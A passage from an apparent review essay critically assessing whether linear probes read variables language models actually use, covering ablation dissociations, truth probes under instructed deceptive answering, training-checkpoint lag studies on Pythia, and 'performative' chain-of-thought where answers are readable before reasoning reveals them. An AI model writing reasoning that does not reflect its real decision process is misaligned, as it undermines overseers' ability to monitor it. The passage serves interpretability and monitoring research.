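| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
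| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

The pattern is clearest for toxicity. Removing about 190 probe-only features cut the score by 60 percent without changing any tokens. Removing about 347 token-only features changed every token but lowered the score by less than 1 percent. Each ablation affected one measure more than the other ablation did, so the result passes Shallice's stricter test.

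The result was weaker for the truthfulness probe. Removing its probe-only features lowered its score by 29 percent and changed a quarter of the tokens, while removing the shared features lowered the score by 93 percent and changed two-thirds of the tokens. Most of this probe's score evidently depended on features that also helped produce the next token.

Palit and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3.2-1B. Removing probe-only features never changed the next token, and removing token-only features always did. But the truthfulness probe was only 55.2 percent accurate, and removing the roughly 11 probe-only features left the probe's score unchanged. The result was only a single dissociation because no intervention affected the probe's readout alone.

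The sentiment result in Llama is also hard to interpret. Removing the probe-only features moved the score from −0.47 to 2.40. Palit and colleagues describe this as a reduction in the score's magnitude, but the score crossed zero and ended further from it than it began. Unlike a patient's test score, a probe's score may have no clear direction for "worse". The direction matters because, as *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* explains, reversing the scale of one measure turns a double dissociation into an association. The ablation clearly changed the sentiment readout in Llama, but we can't say it removed the model's information about sentiment.

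### How much of the result did the method build in?

Palit and colleagues conclude that a model uses separate mechanisms to represent a concept internally and to produce text. But they chose the feature sets to be separate. They put a feature in the probe-only set when they estimated that it mattered to the probe and mattered little to the next token, so it is not surprising that removing these features affected the probe more than the next token.

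A small example shows how this selection can hide a large overlap. Suppose three features contribute to the probe's score and the next token's score as follows:

| Feature | Contribution to the probe's score | Contribution to the token's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 9 |
| C | 30 | 30 |

The probe's score and the token's score are each 40. To account for at least 80 percent of its score, the probe graph must include features A and C, and the token graph must include B and C. A is therefore exclusive to the probe graph and B to the token graph. Removing A lowers the probe's score by 9 and the token's by 1, while removing B lowers the probe's by 1 and the token's by 9. This is a double dissociation even though three-quarters of each score comes from C, the same problem as in Chater's allergy example.

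In Palit and colleagues' data, removing the shared features also had a considerable effect. For toxicity, it lowered the score slightly more than removing the probe-only features did and changed 38 percent of the tokens. The experiment therefore supports partial separation at most, and less for truthfulness than for the other concepts in Gemma.

Selection didn't guarantee the whole result, though. The graphs rely on a linear approximation, which could have failed to predict the effects of a real ablation. Pruning also leaves out features that may together account for up to 20 percent of an effect, so removing the probe-only features could have changed the next token, as it sometimes did for truthfulness. No tokens changed for toxicity and sentiment in Gemma, which is useful evidence that the probe's score wasn't simply following the next token.

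The two ablations also differed in size. In Gemma, the token-only sets contained 1.8 to 4.2 times as many features as the probe-only sets, and the ablation results include no control with random features. Some tokens may therefore have changed because of how many features were ablated rather than which ones. Because each prompt had its own graphs, the sets could also fit that prompt's peculiarities. Some features did recur across prompts, though, and those that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature, so a test on new prompts should be possible.

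### Does the next token show whether the model uses the concept?

A changed next token may have nothing to do with toxicity. If the model continued the harassment report with "deleted" instead of "removed", the token would count as changed even though the model handled the abuse the same way. A nonsensical token would also count. The experiment shows that the token-only features help select the next word, but not that they control behaviour related to the concept.

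An unchanged token is just as hard to interpret. The model may use its information about toxicity only later, to determine whether to warn the user or refuse a request. The ablation may also have changed the probabilities without changing which token was most likely. Researchers could test whether the model uses the information by asking it for a yes-or-no answer on whether a message is abusive. If removing the probe-only features left those answers unchanged, that would be much stronger evidence that the model didn't rely on those features to recognise abuse.

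The toxicity features suggest that the probe may partly detect offensive words, which would explain part of the result. Two features from the first layer carried much of the information about the probe's score. One responds to insults about people's mental capacity, and the other to expletives and slurs. Each appeared in about half of the prompts. The training data paired toxic sentences with polite rewrites on the same topic, so the probe couldn't rely on the topic, but it could still rely on the offensive words. Removing a slur detector needn't change the next word, so a probe that partly detects slurs would produce the same dissociation.

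### Breaking a truth probe into features

*Decodability is Not Causality* tested a truth probe using a more relevant measure of behaviour. The researchers gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and checked whether it chose True or False. They took the probe's direction from layer 20 activations just before the answer. This direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

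They used a sparse autoencoder to split each activation into a sum of features, each with a direction d and an activation f. The probe's readout is then approximately:

w·h ≈ Σ f(w·d)

The researchers ranked the features by the size of w·d, which shows how closely a feature's direction aligns with the probe's. They also ranked them by a gradient, which measures how much the gap between the model's scores for True and False would change if the feature's activation changed slightly.

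The two rankings shared 2 of their top 16 features, 12 of their top 100 and 22 of their top 200. This overlap is small but far greater than chance, which would give an average of 0.6 shared features in the top 100.

The researchers then ablated features that ranked highly on both lists, features that ranked highly only for the probe, and random features. Ablating 16 shared features flipped 13 percent of the answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27 percent. Ablating probe-only features flipped 6 percent, and ablating random features flipped 1 percent. The model always answered True or False, so the ablations hadn't made its output incoherent.

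Removing the probe-only features, however, changed the readout by 24 percent, compared with 5 percent for the shared features. Each intervention again had the larger effect on one measure, so a simple difference in sensitivity can't explain the result. The size of the ablation can't explain it either, because removing the shared features flipped more answers even though they made up only 5.7 percent of the activation's length, compared with 13.9 percent for the 16 features closest to the probe's direction.

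The dissociation wasn't complete, because removing the probe-only features flipped some answers too. It also shrank when the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing the shared features then flipped 12.2 percent of answers, and removing the probe-only features flipped 8.5 percent. The random features are a weak comparison, since most sparse features are inactive on any given input and removing an inactive feature does nothing.

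### Why did most answers flip from True to False?

In one test on 800 statements, removing the 16 shared features flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from True to False. According to the study, the shared features carry evidence for True, so removing them pushes the model towards False.

But the model had answered True to 710 of the 800 statements before the ablation. If True and False answers had been equally likely to flip, we would still expect about 80 of the 90 flips to go from True to False, so most of the imbalance comes from how often the model said True to begin with. True answers did flip more often than False answers, at 12.1 percent compared with 4.4 percent. This fits the study's explanation, but the difference rests on only four flips from False to True.

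The flips lowered the model's accuracy from 40.3 to 33.0 percent, because the push towards False applied to true and false statements alike. The shared features might represent the truth of a statement or a tendency to answer True. Reversing the question, so that the model had to answer False for a true statement, would help to separate these explanations.

The effect also varied between kinds of statement. In a balanced sample, removing the shared features flipped 24 percent of the answers to affirmative statements about Spanish–English translations, but none of those about classes of animals. For negated statements, it flipped 13 percent of the answers about translations and 14 percent of those about animals. The study suggests that the model was more confident about some kinds of statement, so the same intervention didn't change its answers to them.

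### Alignment, activation and the whole direction

The ranking by alignment leaves out how active each feature is. Suppose one feature has an alignment of 0.5 and an activation of 2, so it contributes 1 to the readout. Another has an alignment of 0.1 and an activation of 40, so it contributes 4. The ranking puts the first feature higher, although the second contributes four times as much.

The researchers therefore trained a sparse mask to find the features that contributed most to the actual readout. They compared it with the other methods, removing 16 features each time:

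| Features removed | Answers flipped | Change in readout |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the mask | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The mask's features had the largest effect on both the readout and the answers, so the dissociation disappears for the features that the probe relies on most in practice. The study therefore limits its conclusion to rankings based on alignment alone. The gradient ranking predicted the effect of an ablation no better than the alignment ranking did. Because both rankings predict it poorly, the 12 percent overlap between them doesn't measure how much the probe's features overlap with those the model uses.

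The researchers found two cases where this kind of analysis can fail. In the first, they trained logistic regression probes with different penalties on large weights. All the probes had a training accuracy of at least 98 percent, but the strongest penalty gave almost entirely different top 30 features from no penalty, so the features such a probe relies on depend on a training setting. In the second, they tried the method on a probe for cheating in code written by Qwen3-8B. The sparse autoencoder preserved only 26 percent of that probe's signal, so removing features changed the readout of the reconstructed activation but hardly affected the readout of the real one.

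Removing the truth probe's whole direction flipped 18.1 percent of the answers, about as many as removing the mask's 16 features. The direction was therefore causal, and the study's finding is about which parts of it matter. The study isn't an example of an accurate probe whose direction has no effect on behaviour.

Another of the study's claims is that the shared features "localize" the direction's effect, because removing them flipped two-thirds as many answers as removing the whole direction. One reason to doubt this is that removing the 16 shared features changed the readout by only about 5 percent, while removing the whole direction takes it to zero. If the model's output responds roughly in proportion to movement along the probe's direction, such a small change should flip few answers. The shared features probably had most of their effect through parts of the activation that the probe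 doesn't read. Researchers could check this by splitting each feature's contribution into the part along the probe's direction and the part perpendicular to it, then removing each part separately.

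## What follows when the readout and the behaviour change at different times?

Ablation and patching test a model at one moment. Researchers can also track a probe's readout and the model's behaviour over time to see which changes first. They can do this over training by comparing checkpoints (saved copies of the model's weights), or within a single answer by taking the readout at each token as the model reasons in writing.

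If the readout changes while the behaviour stays the same, the readout can't be only a record of that behaviour. The timing alone doesn't establish stronger conclusions, such as that the model first forms a variable and later learns to use it, because every pattern of changes has other explanations.

| What changes | Tempting conclusion | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The readout, then the behaviour | The model forms the variable before using it. | The probe detects smaller changes than the behavioural measure does, or it reads the prompt. |
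| The behaviour, then the readout | The behaviour doesn't depend on the variable. | The variable was there earlier in a form the probe couldn't read. |
| Both together | The variable drives the behaviour. | Both have a shared cause, or the probe tracks the output. |
| Only the readout | The model ignores the variable. | The behavioural measure is too coarse, or a frozen probe no longer fits the activations. |
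| Only the behaviour | The behaviour doesn't depend on the variable. | The probe was already at its ceiling, or the model now makes better use of the same variable. |

### How one variable can produce a lag

Suppose a model answers Yes or No using a single coordinate, whose average is positive for Yes questions and equally negative for No questions. Within each class, the coordinate has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The model adds a fixed bias of 3 to the coordinate and answers Yes if the total is positive. Training gradually widens the gap between the two class averages.

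| Gap between averages | Probe AUROC | No questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.6% |
| 3.3 | 0.99 | 9% |
| 6 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 98% |

The readout seems to change long before the behaviour, yet the model uses the coordinate throughout. The behaviour lags because the coordinate must overcome the bias before any answers change. The table also shows the ceiling problem, since the AUROC has almost no room to rise as the gap grows from 3.3 to 10. Someone who saw only those checkpoints would think that the behaviour had changed but the readout had not.

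Coarse measures of behaviour cause the same problem in real studies. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on data about being helpful, harmless or both, and tracked the shape of the cloud formed by their activations. In the three models without earlier instruction training, refusals of harmful requests stayed at about 2 to 3 percent while the activations reorganised. But next-token probabilities, a finer measure of behaviour, were changing too. The reorganisation peaked at the same time as this change, or sometimes slightly earlier.

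A probe trained at one checkpoint and then frozen can lose accuracy at later checkpoints, because training can rotate the direction along which a model stores a variable. If the direction turns from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), the frozen probe registers only 60 percent of the original gap between the variable's values, although the variable is as strong as before. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, compared frozen and retrained probes during reinforcement learning on code. A frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while probes retrained at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. Retraining recovered about half of the loss, but a retrained probe may switch to a different signal that happens to predict the same label.

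Two curves can also rise together without either causing the other. More training on geography might improve both a truth probe's accuracy on statements about cities and the model's answers about cities, through separate mechanisms. If one mechanism developed faster, its curve would rise first.

### Lagged coupling in the Pythia models

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested whether a direction becomes readable before it can steer a model. The study covered six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints from throughout training. The sizes ranged from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and the study used eight checkpoints, from step 1,000 to the final step, 143,000. It included four kinds of task: a plain contrast between answer formats, a version with distracting cues, one where the model's prior favoured another answer, and one with interference from related but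 wrong material.

Xun took three measurements for each combination of model, checkpoint and task:

- **Internal readability.** The AUROC of a logistic regression probe on the residual stream.
- **Behavioural readability.** The AUROC of the model's own answer score, s, which is the designated answer token's score minus the highest score of any other token.
- **Causal efficacy.** The change in s after a push along the probe's direction.

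For the third measurement, Xun steered along the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, at the probe's layer. The effect of a push of strength λ was:

e(λ) = average of (s after the push − s before it)

Xun then compared the effect with those of random directions of the same length:

z = (e − mean random effect) / (standard deviation of random effects)

The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.990 in every model by step 1,000, but the models' own answer scores became informative much later. The answer scores' AUROC rose from 0.534 to 0.968 in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. In the largest model, it rose from 0.524 to 0.909 and passed 0.9 only at the final checkpoint. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it levelled off near 0.71.

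Steering had no significant effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, where z lay between −2 and 2. Four of the other five effects were negative, meaning that steering towards the answer lowered its score, and all four occurred at step 1,000 or 2,000. The only significant positive effect was in the largest model at step 8,000, with a z of 2.49, and it had disappeared by step 16,000.

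Xun also measured the typical size of the activation's component along the probe's direction, which the paper calls headroom. In the largest model, it grew 57-fold over training, from 0.038 to 2.16. At the final checkpoint of the three largest models, the effect of a push of length 1 divided by the headroom was at most about 0.11 percent. Xun concludes that the models represent the variable more and more strongly in their activations while later layers use it less and less.

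### Is the steering result strong enough?

The rise in the answer scores is the clearest evidence, because it is large and continues long after the probes reach their ceiling. The steering result is much weaker evidence. If the z-scores were independent and normally distributed, about two of the 48 would fall outside the range by chance, and five or more would do so about 7 percent of the time. Chance explains less well why the four negative effects all came so early, but Xun noticed that pattern only after seeing the results.

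The effects were also tiny. No push of length 1 changed the answer score by more than 0.016, which would shift the odds of one token against another by about 1.6 percent. A typical random push had a larger effect in the two largest models, at 0.029 and 0.033. Xun says the same of the third-largest model, but the figure there is 0.012, so the claim holds only for the two largest. Under Xun's rules, an effect smaller than a typical random one is unresolved, so it can't show whether steering works.

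Pushes of a fixed length are hard to compare across training. In the largest model, a push of length 1 was about 26 times the headroom at step 1,000 but less than half of it at the end. An early push may therefore have produced activations the model never normally has, which could explain some of the negative effects. Headroom rose 57-fold over that period, so the ratio of effect to headroom would have fallen 57-fold even if the push's effect had stayed the same. The falling ratio is therefore not separate evidence that later layers ignore the variable.

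Xun responds to the objection that the steering was too weak by saying that the effects stayed flat across a range of strengths. Xun also argues that adding the probe's own direction is the most direct test of whether a good direction for reading is also good for writing. That is a fair defence of the narrow claim, but Xun only added a probe's direction at a single layer. The birth-year results for Llama showed that a model can have a usable direction that an accurate probe misses.

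Both preregistered tests were inconclusive. One tested whether the onset of control shifts with model size, and the estimated slope was 0.24, with a confidence interval from −0.60 to 0.87. The other tested whether control develops in a consistent direction over training, and only three of the six models showed a trend, which is not a majority. About 35 percent of the combinations of model, checkpoint and task moved backwards on Xun's development index. Xun proposes lagged coupling to explain why both tests were inconclusive, but neither test confirmed it.

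Xun reports that reading came first in all 11 units that followed the expected order of milestones. This adds little evidence, because Xun selected those units by their order. A replication on two sizes of OLMo-2, another open model family, found smaller effects in the same direction. Under the preregistered rules, it could count only as weak because it covered fewer than three sizes.

The data also don't measure a delay between the variable becoming readable and the model starting to use it. The probes were at their ceiling by the first checkpoint, so we don't know when the variable became readable. Steering never became reliably effective, so we can't date the start of use either.

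### Could the early probe be reading the prompt?

By step 1,000, a Pythia model has completed less than 1 percent of its training, so a probe on it may be reading something the model never had to learn. Fadnavis and colleagues' date probe worked on a Pythia model before any training. Xun's study has no untrained baseline, because its earliest checkpoint comes after training began.

Studies that include a baseline with random weights have found that its importance varies with the property being probed. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) trained probes for two kinds of geometric constraint in eight models. For one kind, probes scored 0.718 to 0.739 on the pretrained models and 0.676 to 0.690 on networks with random weights, so pretraining added very little. For the other, pretraining raised the score by 0.174 to 0.220. Each score averages, across classes, a measure that combines missed cases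 and false alarms.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) tested whether a probe could locate a signal injected into the activations of a 32-billion-parameter model, and whether the model could report the location itself. Before the model was trained, the probe was right 37.2 percent of the time, compared with 11.3 percent for a probe trained on shuffled labels. After the model had trained on 8.4 billion tokens, the probe reached 98.3 percent, while the model's answers were still at chance, 11.1 percent. By the end of pretraining, the model answered correctly 89.6 percent of the time. The probe therefore improved before the model's answers did, and the untrained network explains only part of the probe's early accuracy.

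Xun's tasks are deliberately simple contrasts between answer formats, so the label may be easy to predict from the prompt's wording. Probing the models at step 0 and training a classifier on the text alone would show how much of the early AUROC comes from that wording.

### Larger pushes on the same family of models

Ravulapalli and Chadha also studied Pythia but used much larger pushes. Their prompts assigned tasks to six entities, added distracting text and asked for one entity's task. When the model named the wrong task, they pushed its activation from the task it had named towards another, along a direction built from the probe's weights. The push was half as long as the activation.

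In one condition, the researchers supplied the correct task as the target. In another, the target was the task the probe read from the activation. In a third, they used a random direction of the same length.

| Model | Step | Wrong answers | Repaired with correct target | Repaired with probe's target | Repaired with random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
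| Pythia-1.4B | 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 221 | 29 | 18 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8,000 | 214 | 98 | 35 | 7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 143,000 | 182 | 159 | 100 | 15 |

By step 8,000, a push towards the correct task repaired 80 percent of the smaller model's errors, so its later layers could already respond to the push. Pushing towards the probe's target repaired 19 percent, and a study that tried only this might have concluded that steering didn't work yet. Much of the later improvement may come from the probe choosing better targets, though Ravulapalli and Chadha note that their totals can't separate this from the model's growing sensitivity to the push.

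Both studies include Pythia-6.9B. Xun found no significant steering effect in it at any checkpoint, while these pushes corrected nearly half of its errors at step 8,000. The tasks, layers and steering strengths all differed, so we can't say which difference matters most. But Xun's null result evidently doesn't extend to every probe-based direction in these models. The larger pushes may take activations far outside their natural range and can damage correct answers. At step 8,000, steering with the probe's target slightly lowered the smaller model's accuracy over all trials, from 25.5 to 23.8 percent.

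A separate analysis in the same paper tested for a lag directly, using every public checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B. The probe's accuracy rose faster and further than the model's, from 0.261 to 0.972, while the model's reached 0.610. But the analysis detected no difference in when the two began to rise. The estimated lag was a factor of 1.15 in training steps, with a confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.63, which includes 1, meaning no lag. The probe was already above its baseline at the first checkpoint, so it is uncertain when its accuracy began to rise.

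The paper also explains that a correct readout with a wrong answer doesn't show that the model lost the information before its output, because the answer scores may still contain it, as they did in the model that answered YES to every logic problem. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained one decoder on the activations and another on the scores, and the first did not detectably outperform the second on 193 errors from the final checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B. The same concern applies to Xun's comparison, because the probe was trained on labels and the answer score was not.

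### When behaviour improves but the readout doesn't

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found the opposite pattern during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for answers a program can check. They followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 checkpoints, 200 steps apart, and tested it on grade-school maths problems. The share it solved on the first try rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent.

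To measure the model's internal response to mistakes, the researchers altered an early step in correct solutions by adding 3 to a number, swapping an operator or changing the scale of a result. The model then continued from the altered step, and the researchers tested how well a linear probe could tell altered solutions from clean ones at a later number that depended on that step. For the added 3, the probe's AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 across all the checkpoints, a range no larger than the uncertainty in each score. The results for the other two errors were equally flat.

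A ceiling effect can't explain the main result, because the probe had room to improve. The probe also wasn't just reading the altered token, because its AUROC was at chance in the embedding layer and rose in the middle of the network. As a positive control, the researchers trained a probe to tell early checkpoints from late ones. It scored 0.93 at the final answer, which shows that the method can detect a change where there is one. It scored near chance at the reasoning steps, which suggests that training barely changed the activations there at all and so makes the steady error readout less surprising.

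Bangera and Gupta conclude that the training changed which answers the model tends to give, not how it represents arithmetic errors. Their data fit this conclusion, but the behavioural change was small. The share of the 128 problems solved at least once in 256 tries rose from 94.5 to 96.9 percent, a gain of 3 problems. The first checkpoint came after 200 steps, so the study could also have missed an early change in the readout. The model may also have learned to make better use of an error signal that stayed equally readable.

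*Represented but misread* (2026) found evidence for that last possibility in a different task, judging a text's authorship. Post-training changed the models' judgements, but the readouts of probes on the text's tokens changed little. The researchers then replaced activations in one checkpoint with those from the other. From the middle layers onwards, replacing the activations after the text, where the model reads the question and forms its answer, transferred the change in behaviour. So the information about authorship stayed readable while training changed what the model did with it, which probes on the text alone could not have shown.

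### What happens after a probe reaches its ceiling?

A probe's accuracy can stay flat while the activations change. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes to separate morally loaded sentences ("She betrayed the woman") from neutral ones ("She greeted the woman"). In OLMo-2 1B, average accuracy reached about 95 percent by step 4,000 and stayed there for the study's remaining 32,000 steps.

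To see past this ceiling, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations and recorded how much the probe could tolerate:

critical noise = smallest σ at which accuracy falls below 0.6

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. In the Yes-or-No example, gaps of 6 and 10 both give an AUROC of about 1, but it would take more noise to obscure the larger gap. Critical noise therefore reflects differences that accuracy does not.

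In the raw results, critical noise kept changing until the end of the study, and later layers seemed much more robust than early ones. But activations in the late layers were about eight times as large, so the same noise disturbed them less. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the noise to match each layer's activations, most of the difference between layers disappeared and critical noise changed little after step 4,000, so some of the apparent development was only a change in activation scale.

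Comparisons within a single layer avoid most of this problem. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned a model on three sets of text, and peak probe accuracy was between 0.740 and 0.750 each time. The average critical noise was 5.63 after training on bare moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and 6.94 and 7.38 after training on the two sets of natural text. So similarly accurate readouts can differ in robustness, though this doesn't show whether the model uses the information they extract.

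The apparent timing also changed with a harder dataset, whose pairs kept the action the same and varied a milder word, so that someone lied either to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother. Probes passed 60 percent accuracy at step 1,000 on the original pairs, but not until about step 5,000 on the harder ones. The earlier step mostly shows how soon a probe could separate the loaded words in the original pairs, so a claim about when a model begins to represent morality depends heavily on the dataset.

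### Answers that are readable before the reasoning reveals them

Within a single answer, the weights stay fixed, so nobody has to worry about a probe going out of date between checkpoints. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, as they reasoned in writing about multiple-choice questions. At many points along the way, they predicted the model's eventual answer using three methods:

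- **Attention probe.** A classifier that combines activations from all the tokens so far, with learned weights for how much each token counts.
- **Forced answering.** A prompt that cuts the reasoning short and makes the model choose immediately.
- **Text monitor.** A second language model that reads the reasoning so far and names the answer it points to, or none.

On MMLU-Redux, where most questions test recall, the probe and forced answering did far better than chance from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three started low and improved together. The difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS. The researchers call the reasoning "performative" when the model keeps writing as if it were deliberating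 after its answer is already readable.

An ordinary linear probe on one token did not pick up the early signal. Goodfire, where most of the researchers work, reports in its summary, *Reasoning Theater*, that such probes averaged at most 31.85 percent accuracy, with chance at 25 percent, while the best attention probe averaged 87.98 percent on MMLU. A null result from a single-token probe would therefore have been misleading.

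Forced answering makes the case much stronger because it shows that the model could already produce the answer, but it doesn't show that the model had settled on it. An early readout might reflect a first impression that later reasoning could overturn. This happened on one question about Python, where the probe's answer changed after the model noted in its written reasoning that two versions of the language differ. The monitor's delay also depends partly on its instructions, since it could decline to name an answer until the text supported one.

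On MMLU, the later reasoning rarely mattered after the probe reached high confidence. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 when the probe reached 95 percent confidence cut token use by 68 percent and kept 97 percent of the original accuracy.

Han and colleagues used the same type of probe on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. When the model got a question wrong, the probe's prediction matched the model's answer 79.8 percent of the time and the correct answer only 11.5 percent of the time, so the probe was reading the model's own answer rather than the correct one. It also predicted the final answer well above its baseline before the reasoning had mentioned any option, so it wasn't copying a letter from the text.

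In other cases, the readout changes before the behaviour only because the model is about to write the answer. Han and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-4B on puzzles and used a small probe to identify its final answer. The probe's accuracy was 18.2 percent (about chance) sixteen tokens before the conclusion first named the answer, 39.3 percent four tokens before, and 85.7 percent one token before. We would expect a lead of a few tokens from a probe that only tracks the model's output.

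Boppana and colleagues also looked at moments when the written reasoning changed course, marked by words such as "wait" or "aha". These were about twice as common per step in responses where the probe was not highly confident throughout. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, they tended to follow shifts in the probe's readout, but for GPT-OSS they seemed to come before the shifts. These trends also changed substantially with the size of the time window and the threshold for counting a shift, so we can't tell from them whether changes in the readout cause changes in the text.

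### Changing early and late activations in arithmetic

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) combined probes with patching in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. They gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The models wrote out each step before giving the final answer, and solved nearly all the problems. They used linear probes to try to read the values of A and B at every token and layer.

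Before Qwen2.5-7B began its written steps, the best probes identified A with 17.9 percent accuracy and B with 50.5 percent. Once it was writing them, accuracy rose to 97.4 percent for A and 100 percent for B. The probes could read each value a few tokens before it appeared in the text.

An earlier version of the study, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024), reported 99.7 percent accuracy for B before the written steps and concluded that the model solved simple parts of the problem in advance. For the published version, the researchers made sure that no sum, such as 2 + 3, appeared in both the training and test problems. The published version's much lower score suggests that the original probe had mostly learned which digit goes with which sum. That probe could have predicted B from the numbers in the prompt even if the model had not added them.

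The researchers then replaced activations from one problem with those from another, one equation and four layers at a time, while forcing the model to keep the steps it had written for the first problem. Replacing activations from the problem statement had little effect on the final answer, but replacing those from the later written steps often changed it to the other problem's answer. This happened mainly when the replacements covered the equation the model was completing or the most recent one that stated a value it needed.

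Forcing the model to keep its original steps affects how we interpret this result. In the earlier version, the researchers patched the activations in the problem statement from which the probe had read B. When the model then wrote its own steps, the final answer changed in all 2,000 test problems. When they forced the original steps, it changed in none. The early activations therefore influenced the answer, but only through the text the model went on to write. Someone who ran only the forced version might conclude that these activations had no influence.

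An early change can also have little effect on the final answer when the model continues freely. Han and colleagues took the activation just before their model named one candidate and replaced it with an activation from before it named another. The next candidate it named changed to match the replacement in 70.0 percent of cases, compared with 8.6 percent when the replacement came from a random position. But the final answer changed in only 0.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.3 percent without intervention. The experiment was exploratory and used only one model and task.

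### What order in time can show without an intervention

An activation can't affect tokens the model has already written, so a variable that first appears after the model has given its answer can't have caused that answer. But a probe may fail to read a variable that is already there, so a late readout is weak evidence that the variable appeared late. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this kind of failure across the layers of vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the activations for the objects changed the model's count, even though probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, probes read the count accurately, but patching no longer had any effect.

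The order in which the readout and the behaviour change during training is limited evidence about causes, because the activations at one checkpoint don't produce the answers at another. It can still rule out some explanations at a given checkpoint. When the introspection probe was 98.3 percent accurate and the model answered at chance, the probe could not have been tracking those answers. It could have been reading a by-product, a pattern built by the probe itself, or a variable that the model would only later learn to report. The same three explanations remain possible when a probe can read a value before the model's decisions change.

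If behaviour improves while a readout stays steady and below its ceiling, the improvement probably didn't come from the model representing what the probe reads more clearly. The model may still need the variable, which could be tested by ablating it at checkpoints before and after the improvement.

To show that a model has begun to use a variable it already represented, researchers would need to run an interchange intervention at each checkpoint. They would retrain the probe each time and swap the component of the activations it reads between real inputs, which keeps the size of the change natural. Suppose the swap did nothing at an early checkpoint and later changed the answer as predicted, while a wider swap at the same layer worked at both checkpoints. The delay would then be hard to attribute to the probe or to the size of the change.

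## What is the strongest evidence that a probe reads a preference the model acts on?

Researchers can label a statement as true or false without using the model. They have no such outside standard for the model's preferences, so they have to take the labels from its own choices. A probe that predicts those labels may therefore only track what the model does.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) offers the strongest evidence so far that a probe can read a preference the model acts on. The researchers looked for an evaluative representation, which encodes how favourable something is to the model in its current context. "Good" is an evaluative property of ice cream, while "cold" is a descriptive one. They set three tests: the probe's readout should predict what the model prefers, it should change when the model's evaluation of a task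 changes but the task doesn't, and steering along the probe's direction should change what the model chooses.

### From pairwise choices to a score for each task

Gilg and colleagues showed pairs of tasks to two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, and had each model choose one task from each pair to complete. The 6,000 tasks included real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They randomised the order within each pair, so a habit of picking the first task would not favour any particular task.

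They then gave each task a utility, μ, that fitted the observed choices as closely as possible under this model:

P(A chosen over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The model should choose A about 84 percent of the time if A's utility is 1 higher than B's, and about 98 percent of the time if it is 2 higher.

Next, they trained a ridge regression probe to predict these utilities from activations recorded while the model read a single task. For Gemma they used activations at the end-of-turn token, which closes the user's message, and for Qwen at the last token before the reply. On held-out tasks, predicted and measured utilities correlated at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. On topics left out of training, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87.

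The probe can't be reading the model's upcoming answer to "A or B?", because it is applied to only one task at a time. It might still be reading whether the model is about to carry out the task or refuse it.

### Does the probe beat a good text encoder?

Gemma tends to choose mathematics and avoid harmful requests, so a probe that detected only the type of task would predict many of its choices. The text-only baseline was the same kind of probe, trained on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns a passage into a vector.

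The result depends heavily on the encoder. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier post from the same project, used an encoder with only 22 million parameters. On unfamiliar topics, it reached a correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.82 for Gemma's activations. A commenter objected that such a small encoder was an unfair baseline. With an 8-billion-parameter encoder, the correlation rose to almost 0.63, the level reached by a probe on Gemma before its instruction training. The larger encoder therefore closed more than half of the original gap.

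Gilg and colleagues used the larger encoder in the full study. The models' own activations still gave better predictions, and the advantage grew on unfamiliar topics. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which compares probes with text embeddings on stories, explains that such a result shows an advantage only over the particular embeddings tested, and that the text may still contain the information in a form those embeddings miss.

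### The same task under a different persona

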